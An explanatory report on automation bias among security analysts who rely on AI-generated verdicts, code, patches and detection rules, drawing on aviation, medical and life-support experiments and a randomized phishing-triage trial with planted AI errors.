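# Automation bias in security teams that rely on AI-generated defensive tooling

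## What is automation bias, and what do security teams now hand to AI?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, even when other available information contradicts the aid. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, where flight computers had taken over tasks that pilots used to do by hand. Later research covered medicine and industrial process control, and more recently computer security. Security teams now let AI systems, mostly large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text and code from written instructions), sort alerts, write and review code, draft fixes, and write rules for detecting intruders.

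The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a driver misses a new one-way street because the navigation device gave no warning. A commission error means acting on an aid's wrong output although other information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the device past a sign into a closed road. The psychologist Skitka uses both terms this way in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments that produced both errors. Skitka counts it as a commission error whether the person sees the contrary evidence and sets it aside or never looks for it.

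Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, usually because other tasks compete for attention. It is a habit that lasts for hours or weeks, whereas omission and commission errors are single events. An operator can be complacent for a month without making an error if the system doesn't fail during that time.

### Overreliance, model error and disuse

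When an AI labels an intrusion harmless and an analyst closes the case, the wrong label is a model error, but the analyst may or may not be at fault. Overreliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants, and it can occur with or without model error. An analyst who searches the logs, finds nothing that contradicts the label and accepts it has shown no automation bias, even though an intruder got through. If an analyst accepts every label unread in a week when all of them happen to be right, that is still overreliance, although it did no harm.

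For this reason, a single incident rarely proves overreliance. Proving it requires comparing how often people accept the AI's output when it is right with how often they accept it when it is wrong. If the two rates are close, people are not telling good output from bad.

The opposite fault is disuse, or ignoring a good aid. Liu and Gao (2026) note in *Trusting the Tool* that human factors research often traces disuse to false alarms. Security teams have a reputation for disuse. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral researchers inside a multinational company's security team for six months. The staff were sceptical of the researchers' AI tools, and used them regularly only after they and the researchers had redesigned the tools together over several rounds.

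Both faults can occur in the same shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts facing a steady stream of low-value alerts write blanket rules to suppress them and also rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. A general instruction to distrust the AI could therefore do harm if it makes people discard good output along with the bad.

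### The security operations centre and its queue

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Software on laptops, servers and network equipment sends activity records to a central system, the SIEM (security information and event management). Detection rules turn some of those records into alerts. The training organisation SANS asked 444 practitioners what triggers a response from the team (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Alerts from laptops and other endpoints were the most common trigger (86%), followed by automated SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%). The figure for evidence that analysts had searched for themselves was 63%.

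Triage means deciding which alerts or reports are real threats and in what order to handle them. In most security operations centres, junior (tier 1) analysts do this. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes their decision as a choice between closing an alert and escalating it. Tier 2 analysts do the investigation itself, and tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed.

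A common case is the "impossible traveller" alert, raised when an account signs in from, say, Lisbon and then from Singapore forty minutes later. Either somebody has stolen the password or the employee has switched on a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. The analyst has minutes to look up the VPN records, check whether both sign-ins came from a known device and perhaps telephone the employee. Hahn and colleagues describe telling false positives from true ones, under strict time limits and with data scattered across systems, as a key challenge of the job.

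The base rate, the share of items in a queue that are truly malicious or vulnerable, is very low in alert queues. Teams keep their detection rules broad because missing an intrusion usually does more harm than checking a false alarm, and ordinary business can look like an attack: administrators run odd commands, staff travel, and large encrypted files move at night. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that analysts at operational scale process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC that linked about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, to true attacks. This figure comes from one site, and queues differ a good deal, but a base rate of roughly this size explains much of what follows.

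### Precision and recall in a small queue

Suppose employees report 1,000 suspicious emails in a week and 50 of them are malicious, a base rate of 5%. An AI sorts the queue with this result:

| | Truly malicious | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags as malicious | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| AI labels as benign | 10 | 905 | 915 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the AI catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are threats, here 40 of 85, or 47%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that labeled every email "benign" would be right about 950 of the 1,000 emails, compared with the AI's 945, but would catch no threats.

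The tool is right about 98.9% of the 915 emails it labels benign, so accepting each label feels safe to the analyst reviewing it. An analyst who accepts all of them misses a fifth of the attacks.

The base rate drives precision. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of benign items that the AI wrongly flags (here 45 of 950, or 4.7%). Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

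If the AI stays the same but *b* falls to one in ten thousand, 100,000 alerts include ten attacks. The AI catches eight of them but also flags about 4,740 harmless alerts, so precision falls below 0.2%. The two missed attacks are among roughly 95,000 alerts labelled benign. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem as the base-rate fallacy, in which even a highly accurate classifier produces more false positives than a team can handle because attacks are rare.

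Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A team learns its precision by investigating what the AI flagged, but to learn its recall it must look for attacks among the items nobody investigated. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), based on a poll of 536 practitioners, reports that 45% of respondents track the time and money AI saves and 37% track precision, but only 25% track recall.

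Rechecking all 915 emails at ten minutes each would take the analyst about 150 hours and recover ten malicious messages. The same hours might prevent more harm elsewhere, so counting the wrong labels an analyst accepts is not enough to judge whether the analyst relies too much on the AI. The measure that matters is net security, which is the change in expected loss from attacks compared with the same team, on the same budget, without the AI.

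### What the AI now produces

AI-generated defensive tooling means the verdicts, code, patches, detection rules and configurations that an AI produces and a security team uses for defence. Its use has spread quickly and rather informally. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools in the SOC, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. In Bromiley's survey, the share actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Security vendors sponsored both surveys and respondents described their own practice, so the figures are more useful for comparing uses than for establishing exact levels.

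Of the tasks security teams hand to AI, judging alerts is the closest to the core of the job. The AI reads an alert with its surrounding records and returns a label, usually with a paragraph of reasons. In Bromiley's survey, 47% use AI for incident investigation, the most common use, and 39% use it for automated incident response. Trust is lower than use, with 37% confident in AI triage without human involvement and 30% in an AI's confirmation that a threat is real. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners. One was a security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees, whose team already used an LLM to handle impossible-traveller alerts.

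Half of Bromiley's respondents use generative AI to write code for security tasks. Much of this code consists of short scripts that collect logs, test a device or connect two tools. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees used an LLM to build a script that stress-tested a Cisco network device, and did not study the device's documentation first. Skipping the documentation saved time, but reading it would have equipped the interviewee to check the script. Another interviewee praised a SIEM that writes its own search queries as "extremely helpful because I don't need any technical knowledge", but a user without that knowledge would find it hard to notice a query that searches the wrong records.

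In code review, the AI reads a program and lists its weaknesses. Often it also receives the findings of static analysis (automated checks for flaws that don't run the code) and judges which are real. AI can also draft patches, which are code changes that fix flaws. There are few adoption figures for either task, and Bromiley's list of generative AI tasks includes neither. The closest figure is that, among teams that attack their own organisation as a test, 61% named remediation steps and action items drawn from the findings as a benefit of AI. Remediation steps include patches but also many other measures.

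A detection rule defines which pattern of events raises an alert in the SIEM. A faulty rule does more damage than a faulty verdict because it applies to every later event. *The State of Detection Engineering 2026* (Williams, 2026) surveyed 307 practitioners. The security company Anvilogic (2026) reports that 83% use AI tools and 42% trust the tools for core work such as tuning detections. An engineer who tried AI-written rules told Thurner and colleagues that "things were mixed up" because the model lacked specific knowledge of the products involved.

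Configurations are the settings of firewalls, cloud accounts and access systems. The surveys provide the least information about how teams use AI for these. In Bromiley's survey, 42% of respondents use generative AI to write security policies, but that answer does not distinguish policy documents for staff from machine-readable policies that open and close ports.

### False assurance and false alarm

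The distinction between omission and commission errors suits an aid that either gives a warning or doesn't, but an AI in a SOC can also label an alert "benign" and give reasons. In the earlier example of sign-ins from Lisbon and Singapore, suppose a thief made the second. If no tool raises an alert and the analyst notices nothing, that is an omission error. If the AI writes "benign, employee on VPN" and the analyst closes the alert even though the VPN records show no session, the analyst has acted on wrong output against available evidence. That is technically a commission error, but its effect is a missed threat. A study that reported only total commission errors would count it together with the opposite mistake, in which an analyst locks out an innocent traveller.

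A false assurance is AI output that wrongly describes something as safe, benign or fixed. A false alarm is AI output that wrongly describes something as malicious or vulnerable. Liu and Gao draw this contrast in experiments on AI code auditors, where a false assurance is a note that a missing safety check is present and a false alarm is a note that an existing check is missing. Both terms refer to the AI's output, while omission and commission refer to what the person does in response.

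False alarms and false assurances have different consequences. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that locking an account by accident isn't serious, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another thought automated responses were too risky, as they would be if one blocked a payment system. But people inconvenienced by a false alarm tend to complain, while an intruder who benefits from a false assurance will not. Practitioners in the same interviews worried more about missed attacks as they delegated more to AI.

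The table below gives one omission error and one commission error for each kind of output. The cases are illustrations, but the ones about the backup and the mixed-up products are based on mistakes that Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described.

| AI output | Omission error | Commission error | Wrong output behind the commission error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert verdict | The AI's incident summary leaves out a third infected laptop, and the analyst cleans only two. | The AI labels the nightly backup as data theft, and the analyst blocks it despite the published backup schedule. | False alarm |
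| Code or script | The AI gives no warning that its script stores a password in plain text, and the engineer does not notice. | The AI describes a script as read-only, and the engineer runs it although one line plainly deletes files. | False assurance |
| Code review | The AI comments on style but not on a missing length check, and the reviewer approves the code. | The AI reports a check as missing, and the developer rewrites a sound function although the check stands three lines above. | False alarm |
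| Patch | The AI repairs one function without mentioning a copy of the same flaw elsewhere, and the copy stays. | The AI describes the flaw as fixed, and the engineer closes the ticket although the original attack still works in testing. | False assurance |
| Detection rule | The AI covers one variant of an attack without mentioning the others, and nobody adds them. | The AI presents a rule as fit for the team's firewall, and the engineer deploys it although the field names belong to another product. | False assurance |
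| Configuration | The AI's draft leaves a remote-administration port open without comment, and the administrator misses it. | The AI calls a blocking rule redundant, and the administrator deletes it although the traffic log shows it stopping connections. | False assurance |

Some cases fall between omitting a problem and wrongly reporting that there is none. If a code review comments on three lines and misses a flaw in a fourth, it has only omitted the flaw. If it also ends with "no other issues found", it gives a false assurance about the whole file, and a reader who accepts it is relying on an explicit statement. Auto-closing, which means closing items the AI judged benign without human review, removes the analyst who might have questioned a false assurance before it took effect. The human judgement that matters is then the earlier decision that the AI was accurate enough to close alerts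 alone.

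## What did experiments on decision aids show, and why do people stop checking?

A human reviewer protects against a false assurance only by checking it. In the 1990s, psychologists began measuring how often people check, first in simulated cockpits and later in simulated control rooms and prescribing software. In a simulation, the experimenter decides when the aid fails, knows the right answer to every event, and can test people without the aid on the same events, a comparison that reports of single incidents lack.

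### The flight task

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 undergraduates fly eight simulated flights, each a little over eight minutes long. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. These events occurred 100 times over the eight flights.

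Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. On six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, such as announcing a red zone when the gauge was in its normal range. It was therefore 94% reliable both at noticing events and in its directives. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Students could check the aid by glancing at another corner of the same screen.

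The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to flag, a detection rate of 59%. The unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six, a rate of 97%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not fit the reported mean.) Pressing any button, right or wrong, counted as noticing, so a missed event was one the student did not respond to at all.

Commission errors were even more common. On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. When the aid was right, the students responded correctly 94% of the time. They could therefore tell good directives from bad to some extent, but they did so poorly given that a correct instrument was in view throughout.

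The aided students nevertheless scored higher overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they made about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group (83.03 against 71.85). They made about two fewer when the aid was silent and about four fewer when its directives were wrong, for a net gain of about five. If people responded in the same way to a worse aid, the gain would disappear once the aid failed on roughly one event in five. That estimate weights all events equally, which a security operations centre cannot do.

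On average, the students underestimated the aid. They estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when both figures were 94%. Excessive belief in the aid therefore can't explain the errors of the group as a whole. It might still explain some of the differences between students, since those who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44, although Skitka's summary at one point states the reverse). But the students made these estimates after the flights, so those who caught more of the aid's failures may have rated it lower for that reason.

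A different attitude was more closely linked to the errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (0.44) and many more commission errors (0.66). A person can hold that attitude while knowing that the aid is fallible.

### Watching for failures that rarely come

Operators of automated systems often have nothing to do for long periods except notice when the system stops working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this kind of monitoring with 40 people over four half-hour sessions. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions,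 either high or low, and for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

With all these tasks running at once, participants detected 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught nearly every failure whichever routine they had. Evidently they could see the failures but looked for them less often when they had other tasks. The constant group included people with a poor routine, so steady performance, even at a mediocre level, seems to have been enough for participants to stop watching closely.

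These sessions contained many failures, but an operator at work may see one a month. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore put one automation failure into a 30-minute session. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at noticing it than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

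Another group, who had no automation and only watched a screen for a visual signal, also got worse with time. Some of the decline is therefore the ordinary loss of vigilance that affects anyone waiting for a rare event. The comparison with manual control is better evidence that automation has its own effect.

### Alerts on prescriptions

The experiment that most resembles working through an alert queue comes from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine fictional patients, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. Every list contained one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it flagged the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe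 one.

The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the software. If the two disagreed, the students were to follow the reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
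| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error when an alert prompted it) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors of all kinds by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. Lyell and colleagues calculated both percentages from raw totals. Judging by their counts, the total for incorrect alerts covers 356 cases, while the total for no alerts covers only 324, so the increase per case would be closer to 70%. This difference does not affect the rates in the table.

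Without software, the students missed the dangerous medicine about half the time, so they were weak checkers. Only 6% had any training in such software. Experienced doctors would presumably do better with and without alerts, and the size of the effect may not be the same for them. In every case with incorrect alerts, the software both failed to flag the real danger and raised a false alarm about something else, two failures that a security team would want to separate. A student who dealt with the false alarm may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. If so, the rise in omission errors came partly from the false alarm and only partly from the missing alert.

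Some students also rejected correct alerts. They overrode 8.3% of these, often explaining that the patient already took the medicine or needed it for the condition. The same people showed both overreliance and disuse within one sitting.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that monitoring suffered only when other tasks competed for attention. The medical students had a single task and still followed the alerts. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no measurable difference, nor did lengthening the list from three medicines to eight. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the screen helped students pick up where they had left off, and that the long and short lists may not have differed enough in difficulty. People may also skip a check that takes more effort, even when nothing else demands their time. Checking took a glance in the flight task and little more in the monitoring task, but to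 verify a prescription, the student had to open a reference, read the entry and compare it with the patient's history.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Attention is limited, and a task that an aid handles well seems to need less of it than the tasks a person must do alone. They reported both problems in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

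Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how the habit of checking less could sustain itself. Good advice raises people's trust in the aid, so they check it less. As long as the aid works, checking less has no bad result, so they check even less. A visible failure lowers trust and leads to more checking, and the researchers expected this effect to be stronger than that of good advice.

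In one experiment, engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid displayed a diagnosis, and the student could open the relevant readings before confirming or rejecting it. Each reading appeared for ten seconds after a mouse click, so the researchers could log which ones each student opened. All the students had completed several hours of training and passed a test at the end.

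In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. According to the log, 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Those 11 might have noticed the contradiction and sided with the aid anyway, or they might have looked at the numbers without taking them in. Viewing times suggested the second. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as one would expect if they had noticed something odd, while those who followed the aid spent their usual time.

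The second experiment, with 88 students, stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. A questionnaire then asked what the student had opened and what it had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid, and Manzey and colleagues could sort them by the route they had taken:

- *Incomplete cross-checking* (six students). They had not opened all the necessary readings. In the example of sign-ins from Lisbon and Singapore, this would be an analyst who confirms that the device is familiar and never opens the VPN records.
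- *Looking without seeing* (four students). They had opened everything but could not correctly report what it showed. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was in fact far too low. The analyst here opens the VPN log, scrolls through it and does not register that the session is missing.
- *Discounting contrary evidence* (one student). He knew what the readings showed, followed the aid all the same and could not give a clear reason. An analyst on this route sees that there is no VPN session and decides that the log must be running late.

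Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. The numbers are small, and the questionnaire cannot fully separate failing to see a value from misremembering it a minute later. Even so, a record that a security analyst opened the right logs before closing a case is weak evidence that the analyst checked anything.

The second experiment only partly supported the idea of a self-sustaining habit. Half the students saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. Of those 44, two followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students' stated trust fell after the early failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept opening about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail. People's stated trust in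 a tool is evidently a poor guide to how they check it. However, students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a run of 20 correct ones than after five.

### Is "complacency" an explanation at all?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that takes the place of an explanation. An investigator finds that an operator missed a signal, calls the operator complacent, and offers complacency as the reason for the miss. If the miss is the only evidence of complacency, no observation could count against the diagnosis.

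This is a fair description of many incident reports, but it fits the laboratory work less well. Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis, then used the log to count how many of them the student had opened. A student could make an error and still score as a thorough checker, as 11 of the 18 in the first experiment did. The concept failed to account for most of the cases in that experiment, so it can at least be refuted.

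The second experiment gives some support to "looking but not seeing", which a sceptic could call a new label to rescue the researchers' theory. If inattention was the cause, students who checked everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis should have been unable to say what they had looked at. Four of the five such students were unable to, compared with four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis. Five people is a weak basis for a general claim, but the result could easily have gone against the theory.

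The objection also applies in security. Blaming a missed intrusion on a complacent analyst explains very little without evidence of which records the analyst opened, how long that took and how many other alerts were waiting.

### When checking less is the right choice

A deeper difficulty is that checking a reliable aid less often can be perfectly sensible. Moray and Inagaki made the point in 2000: nobody can call an operator complacent without first knowing how much checking would have been optimal. Let *p* be the probability that the aid's output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check exposes the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

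*pdL* > *c*.

For the emails labelled benign in the earlier example, *p* is about 1.1%, so a ten-minute check that never fails is worthwhile only if missing a malicious email does more harm than losing about 15 hours of an analyst's time. Phishing can easily do that much harm. In the earlier queue of 100,000 alerts, with its two missed attacks, the threshold rises to about 7,900 hours. Some intrusions would exceed that, but few teams have the staff to check every alert labelled benign, so an analyst who leaves most of them unchecked may be making the best use of the day.

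Some of the laboratory behaviour looks rational in this way. As the life-support experiment went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, and kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones. They also skipped more steps when checking took the most effort. They completed 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, which required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. In the flight task, students who relied on the aid scored more points.

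Other results are harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. Not checking does not seem to have saved the flight students any, since they steered no better than the unaided group and found the session just as difficult. The monitoring experiments raise a similar problem, because a routine with constantly low reliability deserves close watching. The clearest case is looking without seeing, in which someone opens every reading but takes in none of them, and so makes the effort of checking without any benefit.

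The rationality objection therefore changes what counts as overreliance, but analysts can still rely too much on the AI. Leaving a "benign" label unchecked is weak evidence of overreliance by itself. A better test is whether analysts focus their limited checks where the AI is most likely to be wrong and an error would do the most harm, and whether those checks can still change their minds.

### From the laboratory to the alert queue

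Several conditions that produced the worst checking are normal in a security operations centre. Analysts have to divide their attention among the alerts in the queue, and verifying a verdict takes more work than glancing at a gauge. An AI that triages a stable mix of alerts will also tend to perform at a steady level, as the constant routine did in the 1993 experiment.

Feedback may be the most important condition. The life-support students became careful after a failure they could see. In a security team, false alarms draw complaints while false assurances tend to stay hidden, so analysts could learn to doubt the AI's alarms while learning nothing about its assurances. That is close to the opposite of what they need. No experiment described here tested this directly, but it follows from how the students responded to failure.

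These experiments also differ from security work in ways that matter. Most participants were students, the sessions lasted hours, and mistakes such as giving a simulated patient the wrong medicine harmed no one. The aids also failed far more often than a good triage system does. In the flight task, the aid failed in some way on one event in eight, while about one benign label in 90 was wrong in the email example. Rarer failures give people fewer reminders to check, so the laboratory rates could be too low as easily as too high. The students in the flight task also had gauges that were always right, whereas an analyst's logs may be late, incomplete or altered by an intruder. This makes it more reasonable for analysts to discount evidence that contradicts the tool, but harder for them to know when they were wrong to do so.

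Research on newer AI aids also shows both gains and losses. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, 40 clinicians who read knee scans in a 2023 experiment raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% with an AI's help, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, automation bias caused mistakes on fewer than two scans in a hundred, while the AI's help raised the number read correctly by about nine in a hundred.

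The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well on hard tasks and fail on some that look easier. People commonly decide what to check by how difficult it seems. An analyst who does this with a jagged aid can end up checking the intricate cases the AI gets right and skipping a simple one it gets wrong.

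These models also write out their reasons, whereas the older aids gave a brief directive, diagnosis or warning. An explanation that mentions VPN use and known devices could make checking easier, because the analyst can see which records to open. But reading the explanation takes effort and can feel like checking, so an analyst can be satisfied without opening any logs, even though the explanation comes from the same source as the verdict.

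Finally, the experimenters scattered the aid's failures among the other events, and nobody in the simulation stood to gain from them. An intruder, by contrast, can try variants of an attack until the AI labels one benign, and then reuse it.

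## Do security analysts accept wrong AI verdicts?

Few security studies have given analysts AI verdicts that the researchers knew were wrong. Bono (2025) did so in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, using Microsoft's AI agent for sorting the suspicious emails that employees report.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group (52 analysts) worked through emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The "aware" group (56) saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. Their queue began with the emails the agent had flagged as malicious. The "blind" group (59) worked through the emails in the same order as the aware group but saw no verdicts or reasons, and did not know that an AI had sorted the queue.

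Everyone judged 25 emails as malicious or not, and could not change an answer later. Each email came with a folder of evidence, including screenshots, the raw text, a list of links, pictures of the pages behind those links and cleaned attachments. An analyst who doubted the agent's verdict could check it against this evidence, much as the medical students could check an alert against the drug reference.

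The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which expert graders judged malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study. For a false assurance, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to benign and attached the agent's reasons for a similar benign email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the reasons the agent had given for a genuine one. Bono created false alarms in the same way, pairing a benign email with a malicious verdict. Bono made sure that no detail in the borrowed reasons obviously conflicted with the email. This produced ten false assurances and five false alarms.

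Each queue held four malicious and 19 benign emails with correct verdicts, plus one false assurance and one false alarm. For the aware group, four of the five malicious verdicts (80%) and 19 of the 20 benign verdicts (95%) were therefore correct. The group's instructions gave the same percentages as the agent's approximate accuracy on a very large sample. Unlike the students in the flight task, who had to guess, these analysts knew how reliable their aid was.

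Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a benign email, because a missed threat is worse than a false alarm. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for points by their percentile for speed and ranked the results. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70, the third tenth $55 and everyone else who had made an honest effort $35.

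### Productivity and accuracy

Microsoft's product auto-closes the emails its agent judges benign, so analysts normally never see them. In the trial, the aware group judged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated how the group would have done with auto-closing by combining its judgements on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

On that calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The figure assumes the mix of emails in Microsoft's sample, about 12% malicious, and an agent that makes no mistakes. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the figure falls to 3.1. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and reasons.

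Bono measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The control group, professionals working alone, scored 0.53. With auto-closing, analysts scored 0.93 if the agent was flawless and 0.77 if its precision and recall were both 80%. Most of the improvement came from precision, which was only 42% in the control group, so those professionals evidently flagged more harmless emails than malicious ones. With a flawless agent, precision is automatically 100%, because no harmless email reaches the analyst.

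Recall improved less. It was 79% in the control group and 88% with a flawless agent, but 70% with the less accurate one. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimated a loss of four percentage points with the less accurate agent, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50), and concluded that the productivity gains don't reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial of this size could miss a real loss of several points.

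### How analysts handled the planted errors

The behavioural results cover the whole queue, including the emails that auto-closing would have hidden. The table shows the share of judgements that agreed with the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column measures how often analysts reached the same answer on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed | Difference (points) | p |
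|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.37 |
| Malicious, wrong (false alarm) | 54% | 48% | 6 | 0.57 |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong (false assurance) | 46% | 17% | 29 | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw a false assurance missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these rates represent about 26 of 56 analysts and nine of 52. False alarms made little measurable difference. The aware group accepted 54% of them, but the control group called 48% of the same emails malicious without any prompting. The benign emails that Bono used for false alarms seem to have looked suspicious, since the control group flagged only 35% of the other benign emails.

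Bono reports in the abstract that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts" but doesn't say there how they handled benign ones. In the body of the paper, Bono treats their agreement with benign verdicts as an argument for auto-closing, because a human review adds little if the reviewer usually agrees. However, these reviewers caught 54% of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared.

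The analysts probably relied more on the agent's benign verdicts than on its malicious ones because of the accuracy figures in their instructions, which said that one malicious verdict in five was wrong but only one benign verdict in 20. The previous section suggested that experience might teach analysts to distrust an AI's alarms and trust its benign verdicts, but these analysts were using the agent for the first time.

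The contrast between the two kinds of error is also less certain than the p-values suggest. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the effect of a false assurance between 12 and 46 points, and that of a false alarm between −13 and 25. The two effects differ by 23 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 14. The trial is therefore good evidence that false assurances mislead analysts, but weaker evidence that false alarms mislead them less. Liu and Gao describe asymmetric deference in AI code auditors too, which makes the pattern somewhat more believable.

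### Did the analysts check less, or demand more evidence?

The aware group accepted 86% of the correct benign verdicts and 46% of the wrong ones, so by the earlier test for overreliance, they did tell good output from bad. The question is whether the agent made them worse at doing so.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, treats such judgements as having two parts. Sensitivity is how well a person can distinguish threats from harmless items. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before calling something a threat. Sensitivity is usually written *d′* and calculated as

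*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of threats the person flags, *F* is the share of harmless items the person flags, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the emails that the agent judged benign, the control group flagged 83% of the threats and 35% of the harmless emails, a *d′* of about 1.3. The aware group flagged 54% and 14%, a *d′* of about 1.2. With so few analysts that is no real difference.

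These figures suggest that the agent's benign verdicts left the analysts about as able to tell malicious emails from benign ones as before, but made them require more evidence before calling an email malicious. They missed more threats and raised roughly four fewer false alarms per queue. The same group averages could also arise if some analysts accepted every benign verdict without checking while their colleagues checked as usual. Telling these explanations apart would require a log like the one in the life-support experiment, but Bono reports no record of which files the analysts opened.

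The scoring also gave analysts a reason to agree with the agent. An analyst who accepted all 20 benign verdicts without checking them would have earned 19 points on those emails. Based on the rates in the table, the aware group averaged about 18.5 points and the control group about 15.7. Under the trial's scoring, the aware group therefore followed the agent slightly too little.

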